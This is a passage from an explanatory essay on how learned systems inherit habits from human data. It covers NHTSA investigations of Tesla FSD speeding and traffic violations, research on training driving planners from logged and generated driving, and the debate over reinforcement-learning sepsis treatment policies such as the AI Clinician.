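By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. It sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), with answers due by 19 January 2026. Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could check about 300 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of the answers to 23 February. A second extension gave Tesla until 9 March to hand over crash data, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation*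 (2026). The investigation was still open when Reuters reported on it in May, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded it since.

In a newer case, NHTSA received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists an estimated 1,000 affected vehicles and four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. The petitioner's evidence consists of three videos.

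The agency is reviewing this allegation and has not yet opened a full investigation. It has 120 days to grant or deny the petition. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates the deadline as about 21 January 2027. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

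### Other reasons a car might break the law

FSD's violations alone do not show that it copied them from Tesla's customers. Speeding is probably the easiest violation to blame on human habits, because so many people do it, but it could have several other causes.

One possible explanation for FSD's speeding is that Tesla allows it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its request for exemptions from European vehicle rules, states that FSD will sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic. A car that follows this policy could speed when other drivers do, even if Tesla removed every speeding clip from its training data. FSD's settings, such as "Mad Max" mode, could also produce speeding without any change to the training clips. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argues in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*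 (2026) that regulators should reject two of FSD's speed functions, including one that allows a margin above the limit.

EVWire reports that Tesla's own study found FSD drove at or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of 708 samples. This is useful evidence that FSD rarely drives faster than most of the cars around it, but not that it obeys the speed limit, because on a street where most drivers speed, a car can match the median and still exceed the limit.

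The car may also be using the wrong speed limit. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD over about 400 km in July 2026. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50. A car using a limit of 50 might average 44 km/h, but so might a car that copies people who ignore 30 km/h signs, so the speed alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Tesla did not respond to requests for comment on the test.

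The driverless taxis in school zones have no driver to choose an aggressive setting. The software might still fail to recognise that the lower speed limit is in force, since it often applies only at certain hours, or Tesla's speed policy might allow the cars to exceed it.

Poor visibility can cause failures that have even less to do with human habits. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into whether FSD detects and responds properly to conditions such as fog and sun glare. That case involves nine crashes, one of them fatal.

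Some of the data NHTSA requested for its traffic-violation investigation could narrow down the causes. For each crash, the agency asked which signals, signs and lane markings the car had detected, whether those detections were correct, whether they conflicted with the car's map, and what the car planned to do next. If a car correctly identified a red light and still planned to drive through it, misreading the light was not the cause.

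Showing that customers' habits caused the violation would take more evidence. Tesla could search its training clips for drivers who did the same thing in similar situations, then retrain the planner without those clips and see whether the violation disappeared. NHTSA made 11 requests in its letter, but none was specifically about how Tesla chose or graded its training clips.

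## Driving datasets: drivers' styles and added safe responses

Outsiders can't retrain Tesla's planner on different clips to see what changes, but researchers can do this with other planners using public driving datasets. Several have used these datasets to separate drivers' habits or to add safer behaviour. The most informative tests are closed-loop, meaning that the planner's own actions determine what it meets next. If the planner brakes late, it then has to cope with being too close, whereas a comparison with recorded actions would show only a small error.

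### Inferring a driver's style

In 2018 Alex Kuefler and Mykel Kochenderfer developed Burn-InfoGAIL, which infers a driver's style from a few seconds of recorded driving and then continues in that style. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A policy trains in a simulator while a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from recorded driving, and the policy earns reward when the second network can't.

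An earlier version, InfoGAIL, also gave the policy a style code $z$, such as a number from 1 to 4, and rewarded it for driving in a way that revealed the code. The measure is the mutual information between the code and the run $\tau$,

$$I(z;\tau) = H(z) - H(z \mid \tau),$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the code beforehand and $H(z \mid \tau)$ is what remains after seeing the run. With four equally common styles, the uncertainty starts at 2 bits. If a run narrows the choice to two equally likely styles, 1 bit remains, so the run has supplied 1 bit.

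InfoGAIL picks the code at random, so a policy taking over from a passive driver can suddenly turn aggressive. Burn-InfoGAIL infers the code from the driving just before the takeover.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested Burn-InfoGAIL on a simulated oval track with four styles of programmed driver. Aggressive drivers went fast and followed closely, passive drivers went slowly and kept long gaps, speeders went fast with long gaps, and tailgaters went slowly with short ones. The training data were 960 five-second demonstrations, or 80 minutes of driving. In 30-second tests, Burn-InfoGAIL's speed and position stayed closest to those of the programmed drivers. A policy without a style code kept the differences between drivers for about 10 seconds, then drifted towards an average. Another method inferred the style and held a suitable speed, but it was trained without a simulator, and its errors built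 up until it left the road.

Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, use styles to control the other cars in a simulator. A network assigns each car to one of three style groups based on its recent motion, and a router picks one of that group's three expert policies. Further training rewards the cars for matching real traffic in measures such as time to collision. The full system cut the divergence from real interactions by 85% compared with the best existing simulator, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the styles.

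A style code distinguishes driving habits but does not identify which are safe. Renumbering the four styles leaves the mutual information unchanged, so the training objective does not mark any of them as dangerous. Speed alone would also be a poor guide, because a speeder doing 30 metres per second with a 60-metre gap has two seconds to react, while a tailgater doing 15 with a 7.5-metre gap has half a second. Hu and colleagues add separate penalties for collisions and for getting too close to other cars, and these penalties, not the codes, define what is unsafe. Five seconds of driving on a clear road also reveal little about what a driver does in a near-collision.

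### Learning from every car in view

A car that records its own driver also records the cars around it. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) uses some of those other drivers as extra examples to imitate. For example, while the recording car waits at a red light, another car may be turning across the junction. The method redraws the scene from that car's position and adds its path to the training data.

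The program considers only cars that stay in view and within 50 metres throughout the scene. It then adds up each car's changes of heading, $h_i$, and picks car $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(h_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j/T)}.$$

A low temperature $T$ favours cars that turn a lot, and an infinite $T$ makes the choice random. The team trained an existing planner, PLUTO, on scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. They tested it in closed loop on hard scenes, where the other cars repeated their recorded movements. Each pair in the table gives the overall score, then the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, both out of 100.

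| Recorded scenes | No added drivers | Added by turning, $T$ = 0.5 | Added at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6, 83.0 | 60.3, 82.8 | 49.6, 76.3 |
| 10,000 | 62.0, 83.9 | 72.2, 91.3 | 72.5, 92.5 |
| 100,000 | 74.8, 91.2 | 77.4, 93.8 | 75.4, 92.5 |

With 10,000 scenes, the extra drivers added about 10 points to the overall score. The method adds 0.75 examples per scene on average, because some scenes have no suitable car. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, 7,500 more ordinary scenes would have added only about 3 points, so the variety of drivers probably helped. With 1,000 scenes, the result depended heavily on how the drivers were chosen. Choosing them at random made the planner much worse, while adding two drivers per scene, chosen by turning, raised its scores to 65.7 and 89.8.

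Nobody checked whether the added drivers drove well. Suppose three cars are in view, one going straight, one changing lanes gently and one swerving across two lanes, with total heading changes of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 radians. The swerving driver has a 66% chance of being chosen as the teacher at a temperature of 0.5, and a 99.7% chance at 0.1. Tesla's labellers, by contrast, graded each clip. It would also be hard to estimate these drivers' skill from the log, as ILEED does, because each driver appears for only a few seconds. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the added drivers may be unsafe and suggest classifying drivers in future work.

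The collision scores suggest that this did little harm overall. However, PLUTO also checks its candidate paths against written rules before choosing one, which may have screened out some bad habits. In the team's example of an improvement, the original planner hesitates beside a merging car and collides with it, while the new one goes first. Going first worked there, but the other cars in the test can't react, so the result is a poor guide to when going first is safe.

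### Adding safe responses to the log

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate safe responses instead of searching for good drivers. The responses are for situations where a pedestrian, cyclist or car emerges from behind an obstacle. Recorded driving contains few such conflicts. When the team replayed 33,648 recorded scenes with a standard rule-based driver in place of the original one, they found only three that met their criteria.

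The team therefore inserted hidden road users into recorded scenes, controlling when each one came into view and when it would reach the car's path. A program then tried up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering. An encounter counted as avoidable if at least one combination was safe when started at the moment the hazard appeared. The program saved a safe response as a demonstration, choosing one that stayed in lane and braked gently where possible. It had access to everyone else's future movements, so its demonstrations were those of a cautious operator with perfect foresight.

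The team then fine-tuned a released planner, LatentDriver, either on logs alone or on logs mixed with these demonstrations, for the same number of training steps. The first three measures in the table come from 484 avoidable encounters that the planner had not trained on, and the last two from all 644 test encounters. "Held back" means the car arrived late or never came close enough for a waiting pedestrian or cyclist to set off. The team measured distance over eight seconds with the hidden road user removed.

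| Training data | Hit hidden road user | Safe response | Held back | Hit someone else | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.3% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 17.5% | 103.1 m |
| Logs only | 78.4% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 0.4% | 71.1 m |
| 50% demonstrations | 23.7% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 4.6% | 58.4 m |
| 25% demonstrations | 24.3% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 2.3% | 59.0 m |
| 22% demonstrations, ordinary view only | 26.9% | 41.9% | 22.1% | 2.4% | 65.1 m |

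Training on data that was half demonstrations reduced collisions with the hidden road user by 54.8 percentage points compared with training on logs alone. However, the planner covered 18% less distance when no hazard was present, and it had more late arrivals and more at-fault collisions with other road users. It avoided the hidden road user in 76% of encounters, but only half of those successes met the team's full standard for a safe response.

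Some of the improvement came from driving slowly. To measure how much, Ma and colleagues slowed the logs-only planner until it covered the same distance as the one trained with demonstrations. The slowed planner achieved 57% of the reduction in collisions but rarely produced a safe response. The remaining 43% therefore came from something other than low speed, presumably braking or steering at the right time.

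Halving the share of demonstrations from 50% to 25% hardly changed the main results. The mixture formula for cloning suggests why. Suppose that responses to hidden hazards make up 20% of the demonstrations and 0.1% of the ordinary logs. Demonstrations would then supply 99.5% of the examples of these responses at a 50% share, 98.5% at a 25% share, and about two thirds even at a 1% share. A few careful examples can therefore outnumber reckless ones in the situations where reckless drivers would otherwise have most influence, provided someone produces them for those situations. The 25% version also used half of the available demonstrations, so the experiment changed their variety as well as their share.

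The same formula predicts that halving the share will weaken the demonstrations' influence on ordinary driving, from about 45% to 21% in this example. Yet the planner held back just as often and drove only 0.6 metres further. The kind of demonstration mattered more than the share. The 50% and 25% mixes included examples in which the planner could see through obstacles and so respond earlier. The mix in the last row of the table leaves these out. Its share is close to 25%, but the planner held back less and drove 6 metres further than with the 25% mix. The excluded examples also covered encounters that were avoidable only with an early warning, so it is unclear which difference caused the hesitation.

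The over-caution also appeared in 148 recorded encounters with no inserted road user. The planner trained on logs alone stopped in four of them, while the one trained with the 50% mix stopped in about 29 and drove 41.3 metres instead of 52.9. Some of those stops may have been justified, but the planner trained with the mix caused slightly more collisions. Recorded cars behind it, which couldn't react, also ran into it, raising the total collision rate from 3.4% to 23.4%. When the team let those cars brake almost at once, the rate fell to 4.1%. However, they had to brake in 37 to 39 encounters, compared with two or three for the logs-only planner, and usually harder than the assumed limit for a cautious follower.

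### Learning more than the recorded path

OnCue adds examples for one kind of hazard, but the rest of the planner's training still uses a single recorded path as the right answer in each scene. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) uses offline reinforcement learning to let a planner depart from the recorded path when another has a higher estimated value. The planner uses camera images and the car's own motion to choose among 4,096 possible paths.

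The training log came from programs driving in a photorealistic simulator, with random noise added to their planned paths. Staying close to these programs would mean copying their crashes, so the planner instead stays close to what a human driver did nearby. For each recorded position, the method finds the two closest points on the human's route and blends the paths that the human took from them. The available path closest to this blend becomes the expert-derived action $a_E(s)$. Training then maximises

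$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_E(s) \mid s)\big].$$

The first term makes an action $a$ more likely if its advantage $A$ is positive, meaning its estimated value is above the policy's average. The second term pulls the policy towards the expert-derived action with strength $\alpha$. Without the second term, the planner crashed in 87.3% of hazard tests. The table gives closed-loop results from 137 ordinary scenes and 20 scenes with a sudden hazard.

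| Training method | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Crashes, hazard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Imitating expert-derived paths only | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline learning, close to logged actions | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline learning, close to expert-derived paths | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| The same, with random driving in the log | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

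Staying close to the logged programs gave the fewest crashes in hazard scenes, but the planner completed only 16% of its routes. Expert-derived paths gave a better balance, but the planner crashed in half of ordinary scenes, so it is still far from usable.

How cautiously the planner drove depended on which programs' driving was in the log. The planner crashed in 69.4% of hazard scenes when the log held only very noisy driving, and in 45.0% when it held only driving with half as much noise. With a mix of the two, it crashed in 28.1%, less often than with either alone. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that very random logs contain so many bad swerves that going straight looks good by comparison, even when the car should stop. More uniform logs repeatedly link common actions with crashes, which makes the planner cautious.

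*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human driver's path and adds scored alternatives. For each recorded scene, a program bends the path sideways and stretches or shortens it to make thousands of variations. It simulates each one against the recorded traffic and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. About half the variations got full marks and a third got zero.

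The planner, DriveSTA, learns to produce up to 32 of the best variations per scene. Failed variations train only the part that scores its options, so it learns from unsafe paths without imitating them. In 55% of the scenes with usable alternatives, at least one scored higher than the human path. Nearly all the human paths that scored below 95 out of 100 lost points only for slow progress, not for dangerous driving, so the alternatives mostly teach the planner to get further while still passing the safety checks.

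In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, DriveSTA completed 55.2% of the route on average over 345 episodes. Its overall score, which also reflects how well it drove, was 44.0 out of 100. The best competing planner trained on a similar amount of data completed 53.9% and scored 39.4. These planners differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of training on the alternatives. Rao and colleagues measured that benefit separately on NAVSIM, which scores individual plans against recorded traffic and is not closed-loop. Training on the alternatives raised the score of an early version of their planner from 93.8 to 94.4.

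The alternatives also stay fairly close to what the human did, and the program scores them in traffic that does not react to them. A path that squeezes in front of another car can score well because that car's driver happened to slow down in the recording, even if a different driver would not have.

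## Sepsis treatment records from intensive care

Researchers can't test drug doses on patients by trial and error, as they can test driving policies in a simulator, so they have to judge a new treatment policy largely from records of patients whom clinicians treated differently. Clinicians tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively, so aggressive treatment and bad outcomes often appear together in these records even when the treatment helped.

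Much of this research concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Clinicians treat the infection and support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little support can deprive the organs of blood, but too much fluid or vasopressor is also harmful. Experts disagree about the right balance, and practice varies widely.

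### How the AI Clinician learned doses

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) developed a program that recommends doses of both treatments. They built it from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

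For each patient, the team divided up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis into four-hour steps. The 48 variables included age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatments given, but not who chose the doses. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group served as a state.

Each action was a combination of doses. The team divided each treatment into five levels, one for no treatment and four that each covered a quarter of the non-zero doses, which gave 25 combinations. For example, the highest fluid level was anything above 530 millilitres in four hours. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no intermediate rewards.

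The program counted how often each combination of doses led from one state to another. If clinicians gave a certain combination 200 times in a state and 30 of those patients moved to a particular new state, the estimated probability of that move was 15%. The value of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $T$ is the estimated probability of moving to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward for arriving there, $V$ is the value of continuing from there, and the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99. The program started with a random policy, calculated these values, switched to the best treatment in each state, and repeated the process until nothing changed.

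The team excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times, to avoid untried treatments. This threshold is low enough for chance to make a treatment look safer than it is. If a fifth of patients given a treatment die, a group of five will still all survive about a third of the time, and a program that picks the best-looking of up to 25 options will tend to pick treatments that look good by chance.

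The team built 500 versions of the model from different clusterings and kept the one with the best worst-case estimate on Boston patients held back from training. On the other hospitals' patients, its policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' actual treatment. It recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor. Clinicians had given vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time.

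A value of 84.5 implies that roughly 8% of patients or fewer would die, compared with the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. Halving sepsis deaths by adjusting two existing treatments would be an extraordinary result, so it matters whether the estimate is right.

### Why a better dose can look worse

Suppose clinicians give low doses to 1,000 patients and high doses to another 1,000. The figures are illustrative.

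| Dose | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 patients, 5% die | 100 patients, 40% die | 8.5% die |
| High | 100 patients, 4% die | 900 patients, 35% die | 31.9% die |

Patients on high doses die almost four times as often as those on low doses, even though high doses are better for both mild and severe cases. This is confounding by severity, because nine in ten patients on high doses were already severely ill before treatment. If the death rates within each group held for everyone, 19.5% of the 2,000 patients would die on the high dose, compared with 22.5% on the low dose.

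Comparing patients of equal severity solves the problem only if the record measures severity well. Suppose the record puts 20% of patients in the wrong severity group at random. High doses then look worse in both groups. Among patients recorded as mild, 6% of those on low doses die, compared with 25% of those on high doses, because most of the high-dose patients in this group are really severe cases. Among patients recorded as severe, 16% of those on low doses die, compared with 34% of those on high doses.

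The 750 states adjust for much of the recorded severity, but clinicians also act on things missing from the record, such as how a patient looks. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the core problem in learning treatments from such records.

The right dose depends on the patient, whereas the rule against rolling through a stop sign applies to every driver. A large dose is therefore not evidence of a reckless clinician. The same dose may be careless for one patient and the most cautious choice for another whose blood pressure is collapsing. A method that treated large doses as a sign of recklessness would mostly pick out clinicians who treat the sickest patients.

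Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained policies on records of 19,275 sepsis patients. The policies tended to err by recommending minimal treatment for the very sickest. Nearly all such patients in the log had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the data linked aggressive treatment with death and had almost no examples of what happens without it.

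### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Estimating how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's score came from a common version of it, weighted importance sampling. Each patient's outcome gets a weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clinicians}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes. If the new policy always gives a certain dose and clinicians gave it to a quarter of patients in that state, each patient who received it counts four times, standing in for three others who did not. A patient who received any other dose counts for nothing.

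The weights multiply over a whole stay, so very few patients end up with a non-zero weight. If clinicians agree with the policy 60% of the time, they have a 13% chance of agreeing on four decisions in a row, but only about a 0.1% chance of agreeing on 13. Gottesman and colleagues found that just 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test data had a non-zero weight. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, while the average patient stayed for 13. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

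Komorowski's team softened this rule by assuming that the policy would choose its recommended option 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but mostly the same patients still determine the result. If the other 24 options share that 1% equally and both doses were equally common, one departure from the recommendation gives a patient about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient whose clinician followed it.

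Gottesman and colleagues also noticed that one of their estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients whose treatment matches that policy throughout are those who needed neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they usually survive.

Their paper appeared before the AI Clinician was published, and three of the AI Clinician's developers were among its co-authors, so it was a warning about the general approach. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician directly in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the system's own results, giving no drugs at all scored higher than the clinicians did in most of the 500 models. They argued that the scoring method credits a policy for easy patients and ignores the hard ones, because a patient's death doesn't count against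 a policy that departs from the treatment the clinicians gave.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreeing that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias explained their own policy's score. A policy that scored well because of this bias would mostly recommend no treatment, they argued, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

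That answer is incomplete, because the doses the program recommends are weak evidence of which patients dominated its score. The program learned its doses from the table of transitions, and the team used importance sampling only afterwards, to score finished policies and choose among them. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still score highly because of a few patients with short, uncomplicated stays.

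The reply also reported that simulated patients following the clinicians' policy had a death rate of 22.47%, almost the same as the real 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces the average result of the treatment in the log, but it doesn't test what would happen under different treatment.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to how the program represented patients. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within minutes of a change in vasopressor dose. If both happen within one four-hour step, the log shows a patient with normal average blood pressure who received a vasopressor and did well. The program may then learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. They also built their own version using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, and showed one case in which it recommended nothing for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

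Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour steps were coarse and called them a compromise with the available data. They objected that a different model, trained on a different selection of patients, could not show how theirs behaved, and that one patient proved little. These objections to the example are fair, but they don't answer the criticism of four-hour steps.

The choice of states can matter as much as their length. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering on the same data with 100 groups and a different random start, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices, which makes their recommendations hard to defend in patient care.

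Another piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose steadily as the gap widened. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most doses are small, so the gap is large mainly for patients who received a lot, and those patients were the sickest. Komorowski and colleagues also cautioned that the graph averages the gap over a patient's stay, so someone who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less is counted as a perfect match.

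Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for use on patients. The reply describes it as a proof of concept that needs prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as they are treated.

### Newer tests and trials

*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, still lists the lack of prospective studies showing outcomes among the field's main limitations. Recent work has instead improved retrospective tests and begun to examine what doctors do with the advice.

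*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a patient with the most similar of 21,065 past patients, estimates the risk of death under 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest risk. On 6,928 other patients, its policy scored an estimated 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' policy under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

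The advantage disappeared in complicated cases. The system scored 1.43 points below the clinicians when the plausible treatments varied widely, and 2.98 below when several organ systems were abnormal. Neither deficit was statistically significant by itself, but in both groups the system did significantly worse relative to clinicians than it did with other patients. It did not do significantly worse with patients who were merely very ill. Jeter and colleagues criticised this scoring method, so none of these figures is secure, but a system can clearly score well on average and still give poor advice in the cases where doctors most need help.

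The team then showed 228 critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. The system's recommendations were optimal only 31.8% of the time, yet physicians who saw them chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. When the advice was poor, many physicians picked a treatment close to the recommended one, and these choices were optimal far more often than those further from it.

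The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the experiment measured expert ratings of written cases rather than patient outcomes. But it avoids the main weakness of the logs, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of advice each physician saw. A policy's score in a log may also be a poor guide to its effect in use, since doctors take advice into account without following it blindly.

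Confounding is also a problem in related work on ventilators. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a system that learned ventilator settings from past patients. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator among 283 patients in Seoul, and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. The comparison was weighted, but nobody had assigned patients to treatment guided by the system, and those who are easy to treat may more often receive care that resembles the recommendations.

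Two randomised trials of vasopressors bear only indirectly on the AI Clinician's advice, because neither tested whether a program can choose the right dose for each patient. The 2019 reply cites a trial in which giving noradrenaline earlier improved control of septic shock, the stage at which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports a newer trial in which giving another vasopressor, vasopressin, earlier did not reduce deaths.

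### Learning from deaths what to avoid

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used the log to look for treatments to avoid, because identifying a dangerous treatment requires only enough examples of it going wrong. Finding the best of 25 treatments would require good estimates for all of them.

A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next. The more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end, the less often a policy should choose it. For example, if a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, the policy should choose it at most 20% of the time.

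To estimate these risks, the method trains a network on an artificial reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The resulting value, $Q_D(s,a)$, lies between −1 and 0. With the sign reversed, it is the lowest probability of death that anyone could achieve after giving treatment $a$, assuming the best possible care from then on. The rule for a safe policy is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

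Suppose 60% of the patients who received a certain dose died, but half of those deaths resulted from later mistakes. With ideal care afterwards, only 30% would have died, so $Q_D$ is −0.3 and the policy may choose this dose up to 70% of the time. The method is thus meant to separate the risk of one clinician's decision from the effects of what another did later. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' driving method uses a similar idea to avoid treating a narrow road as dangerous just because a beginner steered badly on it.

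A second network learns the opposite, with a reward of 1 for survival. The program raises a flag when either network's estimate crosses a threshold, so one can catch cases the other misses. A third network summarises the patient's measurements and treatments so far as a state.

Fatemi and colleagues used 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died, with 44 measurements and the same 25 dose combinations. Because deaths were rare, each training batch of 64 records included two that showed the last step before a death. They tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

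A red flag marks a treatment whose estimated minimum risk of death is above 25%, or whose estimated best chance of survival is below 75%. The program flags a patient's state by applying the same thresholds to the median estimates across the 25 treatments. The team chose these settings to balance missed deaths against false alarms. They are much looser than the definition of a dead-end, which requires certain death under every treatment, so a red flag means high risk, and some flagged patients could still be saved.

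Twenty-four hours before death, the program flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, it classified 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead-end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Survivors outnumbered deaths by more than nine to one, so false alarms can make up a large share of the flags even at these low rates. If the 48-hour percentages apply to the whole test group, the program flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived.

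A red flag was more informative when it lasted. Only 0.5% of survivors stayed under one for more than eight hours, compared with 32.6% of patients who died.

The team also looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag, about half of whom survived. The estimates for survivors and non-survivors were similar at first and began to fall four to eight hours before the flag. The treatments given around that time scored well below the five best-scoring options, which Fatemi and colleagues take as a sign that better treatments were available. They also argue that the similar early estimates rule out the possibility that those who died were different all along.

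This last argument is too strong, because the groups could have had unrecorded differences. Doses of fluid and vasopressor also rose sharply at the turning point. Clinicians raise doses when they see a patient getting worse, so a network that learns from deaths may rate a treatment as dangerous partly because the patients who received it were already deteriorating. The team left this causal question for future work, and no clinicians reviewed the flagged treatments.

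Even a correct flag doesn't identify a bad operator. The log may contain a dangerous dose because a novice made an error, a confident clinician took an unnecessary risk, or an expert tried the last option left. Some deaths follow a decision to stop treatment, sometimes at the patient's own request. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who seemed to be in this group, because their clinicians were no longer trying to prolong life, whereas Fatemi and colleagues counted these cases as deaths. The method works without clinicians' identities because it evaluates a treatment in a given state regardless of who chose it. In this respect it resembles the robot navigation method that learned values from collisions without copying them.

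A list of treatments to avoid may also be of limited use to doctors. In an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, one group of physicians saw only the options that the system rated most dangerous. They chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, no better than unaided physicians, and 23 participants said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. The experiment tested the format rather than Fatemi and colleagues' method, because the warnings came from a different model.

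### Staying within normal practice

Gottesman and colleagues recommend limiting policies to treatments that clinicians have often used, because the log has evidence about them and more patients' records can then be used to evaluate the policy. They describe the realistic aim as helping clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

The AI Clinician only loosely limited its recommendations to treatments that were common in the log. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, and in the other 237, 5% or fewer had. *medR (2026)*, a study of reward design using data from 7,501 sepsis patients, uses batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions that are common enough in the log.

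*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) divides the choice of dose between two models. A language model trained on clinicians' decisions gives a probability for each of the 25 dose combinations and proposes a few candidates. A separate network trained on outcomes then chooses among them. The system writes its explanation only after the choice, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the dose. Because the policy's probabilities are exact, researchers can calculate its importance weights directly.

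These limits exclude doses that nobody has tried, but they treat common practice as safe. Suppose 4% of clinicians have adopted a better treatment. A rule that excludes any treatment used by fewer than 5% of clinicians would remove it, but would allow a bad habit shared by 30%.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment (2026)* reports how often its policy agrees with the clinician and what probability the policy assigns to the clinician's actual choice. It interprets a low probability as a sign that the choice was highly suboptimal according to the policy. But a low probability could equally mean that the clinician noticed something missing from the record.

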